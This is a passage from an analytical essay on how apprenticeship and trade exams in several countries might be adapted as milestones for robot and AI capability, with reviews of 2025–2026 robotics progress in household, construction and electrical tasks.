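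England is changing how it assesses apprentices. The Department for Education's *Changes to apprenticeship assessment, 2025 to 2026* (2025) says a review found the final assessments overly complex, burdensome and slow. Under the new rules, which are being introduced trade by trade, some assessment can happen during training, and employers confirm an apprentice's behaviour at work. Electricians who hold City & Guilds' *Electrotech qualification (5357)*, which covers the 2026 amendment to the wiring regulations, must still pass AM2, the industry's hands-on assessment, before they count as competent.

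Canada has the most detailed standard, but its national exam has no practical component. According to the Red Seal Program's *Red Seal Exam Preparation Guide*, every question is multiple choice, candidates have four hours, and the pass mark is 70%. The electricians' exam has 100 questions, and by the published weightings about nine of them concern the group of tasks that includes sockets, light fittings and circuit repairs. The evidence of candidates' practical skill comes from their apprenticeship, which is recommended to include 7,200 hours of work and classes. According to the Saskatchewan Apprenticeship and Trade Certification Commission's *Red Seal Written Examination Study Guide 2025* (2025), candidates must complete their full trade time and pass the exam to receive a certificate.

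A pass on a written trade exam is therefore very weak evidence that a machine can do the trade. Staneva, Rüschoff and Ackerman, in an OECD chapter on occupational tests, describe a 2023 experiment that tested GPT-3, by then an old language model, on questions from 1,149 professional certifications. It answered more than 70% of the questions correctly for 39% of the certifications. GPT-3 had no body, so its scores didn't measure manual ability. The Red Seal Program's *Construction Electrician* page lists a newer standard, with matching exams in development, but those exams would have the same limitation if they were multiple-choice.

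Germany builds its exams around whole jobs. IHK's *Verordnung Elektroniker/Elektronikerin für Gebäude- und Infrastruktursysteme*, the regulation for electricians who look after building systems, splits the final exam into two parts taken at different times. Examiners must establish whether the candidate has acquired *berufliche Handlungsfähigkeit*, roughly the ability to act competently in the occupation. In a related electrical trade, the later part includes a customer order and a system design (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2021). An examiners' guide from BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training, similarly combines a written system analysis with an order from a customer or the candidate's company.

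A customer order is closer to real work than a list of circuits, because the candidate has to get from a request to a finished job. But if candidates bring different orders, their work is harder to mark consistently. Staneva and colleagues explain that the local chambers appoint examination boards, and that the offices that write the exams work closely with industry and use a grid to give each part of the occupation its proper weight. These offices also record how well their tests separate stronger from weaker candidates, but only for human candidates.

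The United States has no national exam for electricians. Federal rules allow registered (government-approved) apprenticeships to measure progress by hours worked, competencies demonstrated or a mixture. Competency frameworks for these programmes break an occupation into job functions, competencies and performance criteria, and a supervisor usually signs them off. States control licensing and often delegate the exams to professional bodies. Staneva and colleagues report that fewer than 60 occupations are regulated in all 50 states, while more than 1,000 are regulated in at least one. A forecast that a robot will "pass the American electrician's exam" would have to specify a state and a year.

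| | Hands-on test | Written test | Judge | Training beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England (version 1.1) | 17 hours in a test centre | 40 multiple-choice questions | Independent assessor | Typically 48 months |
| Canada | None in the national exam | 100 multiple-choice questions | Machine-read answer sheet | 7,200 hours recommended |
| Germany | Usually a customer or company order | System analysis or design | Board appointed by the local chamber | Three and a half years |
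| United States | Varies by state and programme | Varies by state | State board or its delegate, or a supervisor | Hours, competencies or both |

The independent assessor is the most useful part of a trade examination to copy. Companies have judged most robot demonstrations so far, or at least chosen which attempts to show. An assessor who watches all 17 hours of an examination sees every mistake and has no reason to favor any candidate.

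Many jobs have no exam to adapt into a milestone task. Licences and certificates are common in health care, teaching and machine operation, but less common in agriculture, retail and elementary work such as cleaning. Robots may well take on some of the jobs without exams first.

### Grading people by how predictable their work is

The European Qualifications Framework also ranks qualifications, on eight levels that employers can use to compare certificates from different countries. The levels are based partly on the conditions learners can handle. At level 1, people work under direct supervision "in a structured context". At level 4, where Germany places its qualified electricians, they manage themselves in settings that are "usually predictable, but are subject to change". At level 5, they supervise work "where there is unpredictable change".

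As a scale of environmental variability, qualification levels have the same weakness as O∗NET's ability levels, because they measure what is predictable to a person. A cleaner working in a stranger's flat may hold no qualification above level 2, yet a robot that could do a level 4 factory job might be unable to do the cleaner's work.

### The OECD's trial of 2022

The OECD has gone further than anyone else in using trade exams to assess machines, although it asked experts whether AI could pass rather than having a machine take the exams. Staneva and colleagues describe the 13 tasks the organisers chose from German and American tests in six occupations: metalworker, cosmetologist, office assistant, dental assistant, nurse and technical product designer. The tasks included making a metal assembly to a drawing, welding a T-joint in aluminium, moving a partly paralysed patient from bed to wheelchair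 and back, and labelling the groups of teeth in a table. None came from exams for electricians or plumbers.

In July 2022, 12 computer scientists had a week to rate all 13 tasks. Kalamova reports that they answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" on a scale from 0% (AI cannot do it) through 50% (maybe) to 100% (AI can do it). They were asked to consider existing techniques, allow for reasonable preparation and judge only the final result. The materials could be changed to suit a machine. A week after the survey, they discussed the results in a three-hour online meeting.

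The experts' average confidence ranged from 10% to 92% across tasks. They rated the written dental questions much higher than tasks that needed careful hands or difficult reasoning. Chemical waving (a perm) scored 19%, and a manicure scored 35%. Kalamova suggests that the manicure may have scored higher because it is safer and needs less dexterity, but also because its description was shorter. Most tasks with short descriptions got higher ratings, possibly because a brief description leaves out the difficult parts. Forecasters are likely to be similarly optimistic about milestones described in one line.

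The experts agreed on nine of the 13 tasks, and judged that AI could do four of them and could not yet fully do five. They were split on welding the T-joint, the manicure, a computer-aided design task and an office task. The threshold for agreement was low. At least seven of the 12 experts had to give the same yes or no, with ratings of 0% and 25% counting as no and 75% and 100% as yes. Experts who picked among the five ratings at random would have agreed on about four tasks, so nine is better than chance.

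Individual experts also differed, with one averaging 30% across the 13 tasks, another 73%, and the other ten between 40% and 60%. The four robotics specialists were more optimistic on average than the other eight, but four people are too few to show that their expertise was the reason. Some of the 12 knew little about metalwork or hairdressing and looked the tasks up online. The description of the perm did not mention hair type, which affects how long to leave the chemicals on. Several experts wanted a specialist in each trade on hand to answer questions.

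The OECD tried to fix these problems in September 2022. It supplied videos, dropped four tasks that were written or too briefly described, and asked the same experts to rate separate capabilities instead of whole tasks. It took 18 capabilities, such as fine motor skills and navigation, from a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey and picked the few that seemed most relevant to each task. For each capability, the experts rated the level AI had reached and the level a person would need, both on a three-point scale. The OECD hoped that experts who knew little about a task, such as giving a perm, could still judge a capability it required, such as finger dexterity.

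The new questions confused the experts more than the old ones had. Some categories overlapped. The lowest level of "social and emotional sensing", for instance, had the same examples as ordinary sensory perception (detecting objects, lights and temperature). The top level of most scales was "human-like", and the scale also mentioned quartiles that did not match the human benchmark. Some experts could not tell whether they were rating AI's fine motor skills in general or only for giving a manicure. Others asked whether to imagine a general-purpose humanoid or a device built for the task, and whether it would work alone or assist a person. Many answered "don't know".

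The scoring also wrongly treated all of a task's capabilities as equally important, because the OECD calculated the share in which AI matched or exceeded what a person needed. If a perm needed four capabilities and a robot lacked only the dexterity to wind hair onto a rod, the robot would score 75% but be unable to do any of the winding. The September scores agreed with July's for some tasks and contradicted them for others. The OECD concluded that judges would have to rate every capability and how the capabilities combine, and it looked for other uses for the tasks. Its later capability scales rate AI in general terms instead of exam by exam.

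The experts made these ratings a few months before ChatGPT came out. Kalamova notes that ChatGPT soon narrowed the gap on some of the language subtasks they had marked as difficult. They had rated documenting work steps, for example, as a moderate challenge for AI. The ratings can show how specialists judge exam tasks, but not what machines can do in 2026.

### Does a pass mean the same for a machine?

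An exam can cover only part of a trade, and the examiner assumes that a candidate who does that part well can do most of the rest. Skills England's *Requirements and guidance for apprenticeship assessment* (2026) makes this assumption official policy. Each version of an assessment must cover every broad outcome and certain mandatory items, but examiners can choose among the remaining items and can test only part of an item. If a catering standard lists choux, sweet, short, puff and sable pastry, an apprentice can make only some of them and still pass.

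The assumption is reasonable for a person, because someone who makes good choux and puff pastry has learned to handle butter and flour and has almost certainly made the other kinds in training. But a robot fine-tuned on ten hours each of choux and puff may never have handled a sablé dough. Staneva and colleagues themselves object that when a machine does well on one task, nobody can credit it with a general ability that would carry over to a different task.

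The objection applies to only some of what an exam implies. We need no theory of ability to infer that a candidate can do other tasks on the syllabus if the examiner draws tasks at random from a large pool. If a robot can do a share q of the tasks in the pool, its chance of passing ten random tasks in a row is q^10, which is about 11% if it can do 80% of them and 0.1% if it can do half. If it passes ten out of ten, we can be 95% confident that it can do at least 74% of the pool. If it passes 29 out of 29, that figure rises to 90%. The same calculation applies to a person, a robot or a collection of single-purpose machines.

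The draw works only if developers don't know which tasks will come up and every attempt counts. Trade exams deliberately break the first condition by including mandatory items every time, because apprentices deserve to know what to study. Skills England asks examiners to guard against predictability, but the usual danger in these exams is that an apprentice revises the wrong topics, whereas a company could collect 10,000 hours of recordings on the right ones. The draw would have to cover places as well as tasks.

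A random draw cannot show that someone who has mastered the syllabus will cope with situations outside it. Examiners can assume this of people without testing it, because people have a lifetime of ordinary experience with doors, tools and other people. For robots, it has to be measured, and the evidence so far is mixed. Figure's robots managed practised chores in unfamiliar homes more than half the time, but in the models that Gao and colleagues tested, success with one category of change was almost unrelated to success with another. Transferring skill from one kind of work to another looks much harder.

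Even for people, the exam alone does not support that inference. Staneva and colleagues note that American licensing tests seem to be designed mainly to match the content of the job, and less to show that the results agree with other measures of ability. The rest of the evidence comes from the requirements around the exam. In England, an employer had to confirm that the apprentice was working at the required level before the final assessment could begin. In Canada, 7,200 hours is about three and a half years of full-time work, much of it alongside people who would notice a dangerous habit. A robot that takes only the exam lacks most of the evidence that supports the inference for people.

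Supervised work before the assessment matters most for detecting rare, serious mistakes. The English rule that unsafe practice ends the assessment is worth copying, because an average score can hide a lethal error. But the rule only catches mistakes made during the assessment. A robot that leaves a circuit live in one job out of 20 has a 95% chance of avoiding that mistake in a single attempt. To be 95% confident that the robot's error rate is below one in 20, a tester would have to see 59 jobs in a row without the error. Examiners don't require this of apprentices, because supervisors have already watched them do the job hundreds of times.

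Staneva and colleagues reply to this objection that tests of literacy or general intelligence matter only because they point to an underlying ability, which a machine may not have. Occupational exam tasks have "considerable meaning on their own", since a nurse who moves a patient safely has done part of a nurse's job. They accept that a pass is little evidence of how a machine would do on other tasks, but it would still show whether the machine can do something typical of the occupation. They also expected concrete tasks to help the experts avoid arguing about how general the machine was supposed to be, as they had in the OECD's earlier literacy tests.

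The 2022 trial did not bear out that hope. In the July discussions, experts still had to choose between imagining a general-purpose system without the right training and an expensive machine built for one task, and their choice affected their ratings. They could also assume that materials were adapted to suit the machine, so they could give a high rating based on a narrow device that could do nothing else. Forecasters of general capability need to know what sort of machine must produce the result, but a concrete task specifies only the result.

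The rest of the reply holds for some tasks better than others. A robot that welds a sound T-joint has made something a workshop could use, and one that prepares dental instruments for sterilising has saved an assistant some work. But the practice circuits in an electrician's test bay matter only as evidence that the person who wired them could wire a house. A robot's work in the same bay would be evidence that it could wire a house only to the extent that someone had also tested it in houses.

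## How close are robots to trade work in late 2026?

Companies rarely show a robot attempting a whole trade job, whether in a test bay or a home, so forecasters have to judge how close robots are to trade work from smaller tasks. The most useful starting point is Rivière and Denain's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, although some of its ratings are already becoming outdated.

### Fourteen tasks and five stages

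Rivière and Denain chose 14 tasks from industry, the home and navigation. They wanted tasks that matter economically, that use skills needed elsewhere, and that companies had demonstrated often enough for an outsider to judge. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places.

They then put each task at one of five stages. At the early research stage, robots have shown only fragments of the task. At the "significant limits in lab" stage, robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At the "validated in lab" stage, robots have shown most of the required abilities, with reasonable reliability, in controlled settings. A pilot deployment is real use within a limited area or scope, and a production deployment is commercial use with proven economic value.

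| Task | Domain | Stage, February 2026 | Main limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Home | Early research | People still peeled and cut the ingredients |
| Assemble flat-pack furniture | Industry | Early research | A person did the screwing |
| Connect cables inside a PC case | Industry | Significant limits in lab | Robots had tried only ports that are easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Industry | Significant limits in lab | No tests with new keys, locks or shoes |
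| Water plants | Home | Significant limits in lab | Spills, and water on the leaves |
| Clean a kitchen | Home | Significant limits in lab | No robot did the dishes, storage and surfaces together |
| Take out the rubbish | Home | Significant limits in lab | No robot had lifted a bag out of its bin or closed it |
| Fold basic laundry | Home | Validated in lab | Paid work covered only towels and napkins |
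| Tidy a bedroom | Home | Validated in lab | Robots often needed more than one try |
| Sort packages on a conveyor | Industry | Validated in lab | About four times slower than a worker |
| Carry a person through a building | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Mostly fixed, mapped buildings |
| Deliver food | Navigation | Pilot deployment | Small zones in a handful of cities |
| Pick and place varied items | Industry | Production deployment | Robots worked apart from people or needed staff to position them |
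| Work underwater | Navigation | Production deployment | About two hours of battery life |

The stages reflect both how far robots have progressed and how hard each task is. Nobody had shown a robot taking a bag out of a bin or closing it, yet the rubbish task ranks above furniture assembly because Rivière and Denain consider it simpler. Some of the evidence is indirect. Their estimate that warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time comes from interviews with roboticists, and they infer the reliability of underwater vehicles from years of commercial use.

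The table suggests that robots work autonomously where their surroundings are controlled or forgiving. A warehouse owner can arrange the building around the robot, and a vehicle filming a pipeline in the open sea can drift a little without harm. Conditions that are harsh for people are therefore not necessarily hard for robots. Driverless trucks haul ore at remote mines, and one humanoid walked through snow for hours at −47°C. Plumbing under a kitchen sink is harder for a robot because nobody has arranged the cupboard for it, and a pipe cut a few millimetres short may leak.

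A high rating is also poor evidence of general capability. Rivière and Denain note that the tasks in commercial use are simple ones that purpose-built systems already do well, while companies mostly use robot foundation models for harder household and assembly tasks. Those models are catching up with models trained for single tasks. In a Toyota Research Institute comparison covering 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts, one fine-tuned foundation model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all tasks. A rise from "early research" to "validated in lab" by a foundation model would be a better warning of general capability than another warehouse contract.

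Newer figures support the production rating for picking and placing. On 3 December, Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026) reported that the fleet is unloading about 800,000 cases a week, which would add another 50 million in roughly 14 months. The count is the company's own and does not show how often staff had to clear a jam.

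The household ratings are harder to update. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cited the 88% failure rate from Stanford's AI Index in April. In September, Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in strangers' homes. The two numbers are compatible because Figure picked three chores and trained for all of them. Its trial strengthens the "validated in lab" rating for tidying, and arguably goes beyond it, because it took place in people's homes.

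### Cables, small parts and furniture

Connecting cables is the closest of the 14 tasks to an electrician's work. Rivière and Denain required a robot to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer, which then had to start normally. No robot had tried. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 had plugged in and removed cables on a computer's front panel, and a research system had inserted four types of rigid connector without failing, at 27 seconds each. The Chinese battery maker CATL says that its humanoids fit connectors into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. If so, that is the most impressive of the three results, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, although robots on a production line handle the same kind of battery pack repeatedly.

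Robot hands became much more accurate in March 2026. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) covers four tasks: driving a tiny screw with an electric screwdriver, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a power cord. Such work is difficult. The screwdriver's tip, for example, is about ten centimetres from the robot's grip, so a tilt of one degree moves the tip by 1.7 millimetres, more than half the width of the 3-millimetre screw.

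The company's general robot model could already pick up the tool and bring it close. To improve the last stage, the engineers trained the model to produce a short summary of what it knows about the current scene. Two much smaller networks use that summary. One adjusts the large model's proposed movement, and the other estimates how well the adjusted movement will turn out. Because these networks are small, they can update hundreds of times a second while the robot practises. A penalty for straying from the large model's proposal keeps the movements it tries sensible.

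Training the robot to insert an Ethernet cable took two hours, including only 15 minutes of robot data. After training, the median insertion took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for people steering the robot. Half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every human-steered demonstration in the data.

These are the company's own measurements, and people steering a robot are slower than people using their hands. Even so, the result weakens one reason for the low rating on precise insertion, that robots worked three to five times slower than people. Another reason still holds, because Rivière and Denain wanted success with new examples of an object, and Physical Intelligence reported on connectors that its robots had practised. Earlier results had the same gap. DeepMind's shoelace-tying robot succeeded 70% of the time after learning from 2,000 demonstrations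 of an easy version of the task, but only 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations of a messier version.

This kind of practice also depends on failures being minor and results being clear quickly. A plug is either in or out, and a missed attempt takes a second. A plumber can test a new joint by turning on the water, but a slightly loose terminal in a socket may work perfectly for months before it overheats. A robot could practise terminals on a bench with an instrument that measures tightness, but somebody would have to build the bench first.

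Progress on furniture has come mostly in planning. Zewe (2025), in *Robot, make me a chair*, describes a system from MIT and elsewhere that designs a simple chair from a conversational request and has a robot assemble it. *Fabrica* (2025) presents a two-armed robot that plans the order of assembly and its grips from a digital model of the parts, then inserts the parts using skills learned in simulation. Carnegie Mellon University's *Prompt-to-Product* has the longest builds of the three, with brick models of more than 100 pieces that take the robot over half an hour to assemble.

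The Carnegie Mellon system comes closest to the Lego milestone in the surveys of AI researchers, which is to build any set from its instructions. But its software creates its own design, so it never has to read a printed diagram and can avoid designs that are awkward for the robot to build. Assembling a flat-pack dressing table involves cam locks, thin panels and drawings meant for people, so the February rating of "early research" for furniture still looks right.

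### Robots on building sites

Construction sites change every day, which should make them hard for robots. The robots that contractors use mostly avoid this difficulty by doing one step over a large area. Construction Owners' *Contractors Embrace Construction Robotics* names two of the most common. Dusty Robotics' machine prints the building plan on the floor at full size to show workers where the walls and pipes go, and Canvas's machine fills and sands the joints in drywall. Large American contractors, including Turner and Suffolk, use both.

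The manufacturer of a rival finishing robot, the Okibo EG7+, claims it can reach walls 24 feet high without markers or a wireless connection (Construction Owners, *Okibo Launches EG7+ Finishing Robot in U.S*). The robot weighs about 800 pounds. That is suitable for a new office block, but patching the hole a plumber has cut in an upstairs bathroom wall requires a robot that can climb stairs.

Survey figures on how many contractors use robots conflict. BuiltWorlds (2026), a construction-industry network that surveys contractors, reports that 79% used them to some degree in 2026, up from 29% in 2025. But Building Design + Construction's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* (2025), also citing BuiltWorlds, gave the 2025 figure as 46%, down from 65%. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) puts the yearly rise at nearly 45%, which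 matches neither account. Changes in the definition of "use" may explain some of the differences, but the figures are too inconsistent to establish a trend.

Most robots on building sites measure and mark, while people do the trade work. In BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026), 19% of contractors used robots selectively and 16% regularly across projects, and none called them a standard part of operations. Layout was the most common use at 45%, followed by scanning finished work at 35%, and every other use was at 6% or below. A year earlier, Construction Briefing had listed drilling and moving materials among the main uses, so those are either less common than they seemed or still confined to a few firms.

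Electrical work shows a similar division of labour. *Autonomous Robots Install Solar Panels 3 Times Faster* explains that at solar farms, which have thousands of identical panels in rows, robots lift the panels into place while skilled workers guide them, fasten them and make the electrical connections. The title refers to a demonstration in Texas by the contractor Rosendin, in which two people with robots outpaced a manual crew of three or four. The method has now spread beyond trials. PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026) reports that another company, Maximo, had used robots to install 100 megawatts of panels at one Californian project by March.

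Robots have also started to operate breaker panels. *Robots at the Breaker Panel Are Tackling Arc Flash Head-on* (Christman, 2026) describes Sparky, a robot that flips large breakers so that nobody has to stand in front of them. An arc flash, a violent electrical discharge through the air, can kill a person at the panel. The electrician still checks the conditions, makes the decisions and directs the robot from a safe distance. Sparky is useful, but because a person directs it, its spread would not be a leading indicator of general AI capability.

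A Chinese demonstration comes closer to an electrician's handwork. BOL News reports that a robot stripped the insulation from a 10-kilovolt power line with a laser, attached branch wires and secured the connections. The praise in the report comes from a technician at the utility that helped develop the robot, and the report doesn't make clear how much of the job people directed. Stripping and joining a wire is therefore within reach of a purpose-built machine, at least on an exposed line.

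Researchers are trying to teach robots such skills more generally. Syracuse University's *Civil and Environmental Engineering Research Team Develops Humanoid Robot* reports that a humanoid reproduced 30 skills after watching construction workers perform them, whereas Sakib and colleagues scripted four actions. But a skill involves more than its motions, since a worker swinging a hammer also feels whether the nail is bending.

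### A house cleaner with a remote pilot

Customers can now pay for robots to work in ordinary homes, which are closer to a repair worker's surroundings than any building site is. *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) describes Tau Robotics, a San Francisco company betting that humanoids can handle clutter that earlier machines could not. Tau charges $60 for a weekly cleaning by two robots or $100 for a single visit. People pilot the robots remotely, and Tau uses the recordings to train models that it hopes will replace the pilots.

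The best evidence on how well this works comes from an MIT Technology Review reporter who booked a cleaning without at first disclosing their profession. According to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026), the first robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed heat, which had shut down the pilot's equipment, and did not charge for the visit. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over.

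Tau's cofounder says its robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, though vacuuming is the most forgiving household chore. To make beds and fold laundry, the robot copies a human pilot's movements, but it was slow and clumsy even then. Because a person was supplying the judgement, some of the remaining difficulty must lie in the hardware and the connection between pilot and robot. Tau had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, and the experts CBS News consulted for *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption to take years.

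### What AI models know about a trade

A robot with perfect hands would still need to know the trade. Language models do well on written exams, which test part of that knowledge, but much of it is harder to write down. *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025) tested models on this kind of knowledge with a job that most machinists would find routine. Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who had also machined prototype rocket parts, gave leading models the details of a small brass part and asked for a plan to make it on a computer-controlled mill and lathe.

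Most models missed flat surfaces and holes on the part, or described holes that did not exist. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt out of four, but its machining plans had other errors. The part was more than ten times as long as it was wide, so it would bend or vibrate under the cutting tool, and the plans did not account for this. Gemini also proposed clamping one end in a block, machining the exposed features, and then turning the block to drill a hole that lay inside the clamp.

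When Karvonen asked about the vibration, Gemini suggested the textbook fix of supporting the far end. On soft brass that thin, the pressure could make the part bow. An experienced machinist might instead start with a bar four times the final width and cut it down in one deep pass, so that the uncut metal holds the part steady. General advice favours several light passes, so a model trained only on that advice is likely to choose the wrong method.

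Karvonen used one part and was the only judge, but anyone who pictures the clamp can see that the plan is impossible. The models tested were from early 2025, and Anthropic found that newer ones are better at supervising a robot. Anthropic's work involved simple handling, though, so it doesn't show whether a 2026 model would plan the brass part correctly.

Knowledge and physical skill also still tend to be in separate models. Plumbers constantly think through alternative approaches when they face an unfamiliar joint. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* reports that π0.7 does not do this before it acts, and that its makers only hint at adding the ability in the future.

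Karvonen blamed the errors mainly on missing data. Programmers' work is recorded in code and change histories, but the only record of a machinist's decisions is the finished part. Learning by trial and error is also slow and expensive. Karvonen admitted causing thousands of dollars of damage as a beginner, and some faults, such as rot behind badly applied waterproofing, take years to appear.

### Recording tradespeople at work

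HUMXN (2026), a company that sells training data to AI and robotics developers, has since set out to supply that missing record. In October it announced that it would pay for some home plumbing, electrical, heating or cleaning work in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami, with the technician wearing recording equipment throughout the job.

These recordings could show what instructional videos leave out, such as what a technician checks first after hearing a complaint, which explanations they reject and what they do when a part does not fit. HUMXN chose three cities partly for their different climates and buildings, since a plumber in an old Chicago property meets different problems from one in Miami. But HUMXN decides which appointments qualify, and a camera cannot capture how hard a plumber pulls on a wrench. The company has announced a way to collect data, which does not show that a robot can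 learn a trade from it.

Recordings of people at work can plausibly help robots. According to The Robot Report, the company Generalist pretrained its GEN-1 model without any robot data, and in some tests the model matched its predecessor with a tenth of the task-specific data. If an electrician takes half an hour to replace a socket, 20 recorded visits would provide ten hours of material, about as much as recent robot models needed for a new chore. However, those models were trained on recordings that better matched their own arms.

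Recordings like these also make trade milestones harder to interpret, because a robot's training data could eventually include thousands of home repairs. Anyone testing a robot on a socket should ask the developer how many hours of home-repair recordings the robot was trained on.

### What no robot has been shown doing

Robots have now publicly demonstrated parts of many trade jobs. But no autonomous robot appears to have demonstrated any of the steps in the right-hand column below for a repair in an occupied house.

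| Part of the job | Nearest thing shown | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out why a socket is dead | Chatbots suggest likely causes | Taking readings and ruling causes out one by one |
| Making the supply safe | A remotely controlled robot flips a breaker | Choosing the right breaker and checking that the wires are dead |
| Running a new cable | Robots push plugs into exposed ports | Feeding a limp cable through a finished wall |
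| Connecting old wires | A utility's robot strips and joins wires on a power line | Working with short or brittle wires in a small wall box |
| Fitting a valve under a sink | A robot drives a tiny screw after practice | Cutting the pipe in place and sealing both ends |
| Finishing the job | Large robots fill and sand new drywall | Testing for leaks and patching one hole to match an old wall |

The wire connection is probably the nearest of these tasks. It is short, a team can rehearse it on a bench, and recent gains in precision apply to it directly. Running a cable through a closed wall looks much further off, because electricians work largely by feel, pushing and twisting the cable past obstacles they can't see, and several of the best robot models work from cameras alone.

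Fault finding is a different kind of gap. Models may already be able to list the common causes of a dead socket, and today's robots are accurate enough that one could hold a meter's probes against two terminals. Somebody would still have to combine these abilities so that each reading determines what the robot opens next. The robot would also have to use what it finds to decide when to stop. For example, an electrician who finds scorched insulation behind a socket may have to leave the power off and tell the householder that the whole circuit needs replacing.

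## Do physical milestones come before general capability or after it?

A robot that traced a dead socket to scorched insulation and then decided to leave the power off would combine perception, planning, dexterity and judgement. Its developers cannot write a separate program for every surprise in a house that nobody has prepared, so a robot that can do this in many unfamiliar houses has to have broad abilities. This is the main reason to expect success at trade work to be an early sign of general capability.

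But this argument leaves the timing open. If only a generally capable machine could do a repair, the repair would give no advance warning of general capability. The milestone would be a leading indicator only if robots reached a tradesperson's standard while AI still failed at much of the rest of human work.

It would make sense for physical milestones to come before general capability if machines needed bodies to become intelligent. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) notes that some AI researchers hold this view, though the paper itself does not tie intelligence to any particular body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) distinguishes grounding from embodiment, which this view conflates. Grounding gives a symbol its meaning by linking it consistently to something outside itself, while embodiment is presence in physical space. A program that writes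 a proof and gets an error back from a proof checker has some contact with a reality outside its own symbols, but it has no body. In 2026, AI systems have produced original proofs on long-standing open problems without handling physical objects, which fits this distinction well.

### What 2026 shows about the order

These proofs are also the best evidence that physical milestones trail. In 2023 AI researchers expected a machine to wire a house before one solved a problem of that kind, but the opposite happened. In September 2026 Figure's robots still failed in nearly half of their attempts at practised chores. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all visible progress in AI is in knowledge work, and that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. Part of that difference is in access, because a company can give a chatbot to millions of people overnight,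 while each robot has to be built and could break something.

General capability had not arrived by then either. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, judged in August that AI was not close to doing all the work people can do (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). He compared an AI agent running a small store to a child with a lemonade stand. Binder is not a sceptic about AI, since he expects general capability to bring capable robots soon after it. Physical milestones have therefore come after some of the hardest intellectual ones, but they could still come before general capability.

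### Why robots are behind

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but most robot data has to be collected on purpose. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that OXE, a large pool of robot recordings, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens (the small units models divide data into) as the text used to train a large language model. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* adds that teleoperated recordings often cover only a narrow range of places and tasks.

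It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates that training would require about 70,000 years of robot data. It then divides that by 100, because in one experiment researchers turned 10 real demonstrations into 1,000 simulated ones. A thousand robots working around the clock could collect the remaining 700 years of data in about eight months. The hundredfold reduction is the weak point. It would probably be smaller for trade work, because a limp cable inside a finished wall is much harder to simulate than a rigid object on a table.

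There is good evidence that a shortage of data is part of the problem, since models coped better with unfamiliar conditions when developers trained them on larger and more varied robot recordings. It is unknown whether enough data would close the whole gap, but companies are now collecting it fast enough to find out. If Figure really records people for 50,000 hours a day, it will pass 700 years of recordings in about four months. However, recordings of human hands are less directly useful than recordings of robots.

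The evidence on hardware is more mixed. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* notes that an average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while a leading five-fingered robot hand can carry four kilograms. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, compared with 94 touch sensors on a hand from the Chinese robot maker Unitree. Binder replies that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that operators have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s.

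Remote control is the most useful test here because a person supplies the intelligence, so any remaining difficulty lies in the machine or the connection. Results vary by job. Skilled operators usually managed to fold shirts with an unfamiliar robot arm, so hardware was not the main obstacle to that task, but Tau's human-piloted cleaners were clumsy. If an electrician could replace a socket by remote control, that would show that existing grippers are good enough and only the software is missing.

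Robots' bodies also have to last. In a debate published as *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that poor brains hold humanoid robots back more than poor bodies. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts more weight on hands, energy use and repair costs. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week is not worth buying, however well it thinks. Lee's example is Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well when he visited them six years earlier, and he expected them to be everywhere soon, but they are still far from common.

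Physical trials also take more time and labor. Software can attempt a proof many times and check each attempt automatically, but a robot has to attempt a repair in real time, and someone has to restore the wall afterward. *SEAR* (2026) tested how well seven leading AI models could improve robots using the robots' own experience, with 330 simulated tasks but only five physical ones. Physical failures also do more harm, as Inference Magazine illustrates by comparing a chatbot that invents facts with a self-driving car that does the same.

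Some of this work may not shrink as models grow. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes the parts of the problem that more data and larger models can reduce from those that remain as engineering on each particular robot. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a stronger claim in an economic model. The amount of a task that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is human labour, Q is computing power and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of labour. The model gives physical tasks a much higher α than cognitive ones, and some of them an infinite α, so that computing power adds nothing and people have to do the work. This is a clear way to describe a permanent gap, but the infinite values are an assumption, so the model is not evidence that such tasks exist.

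### Definitions with and without a body

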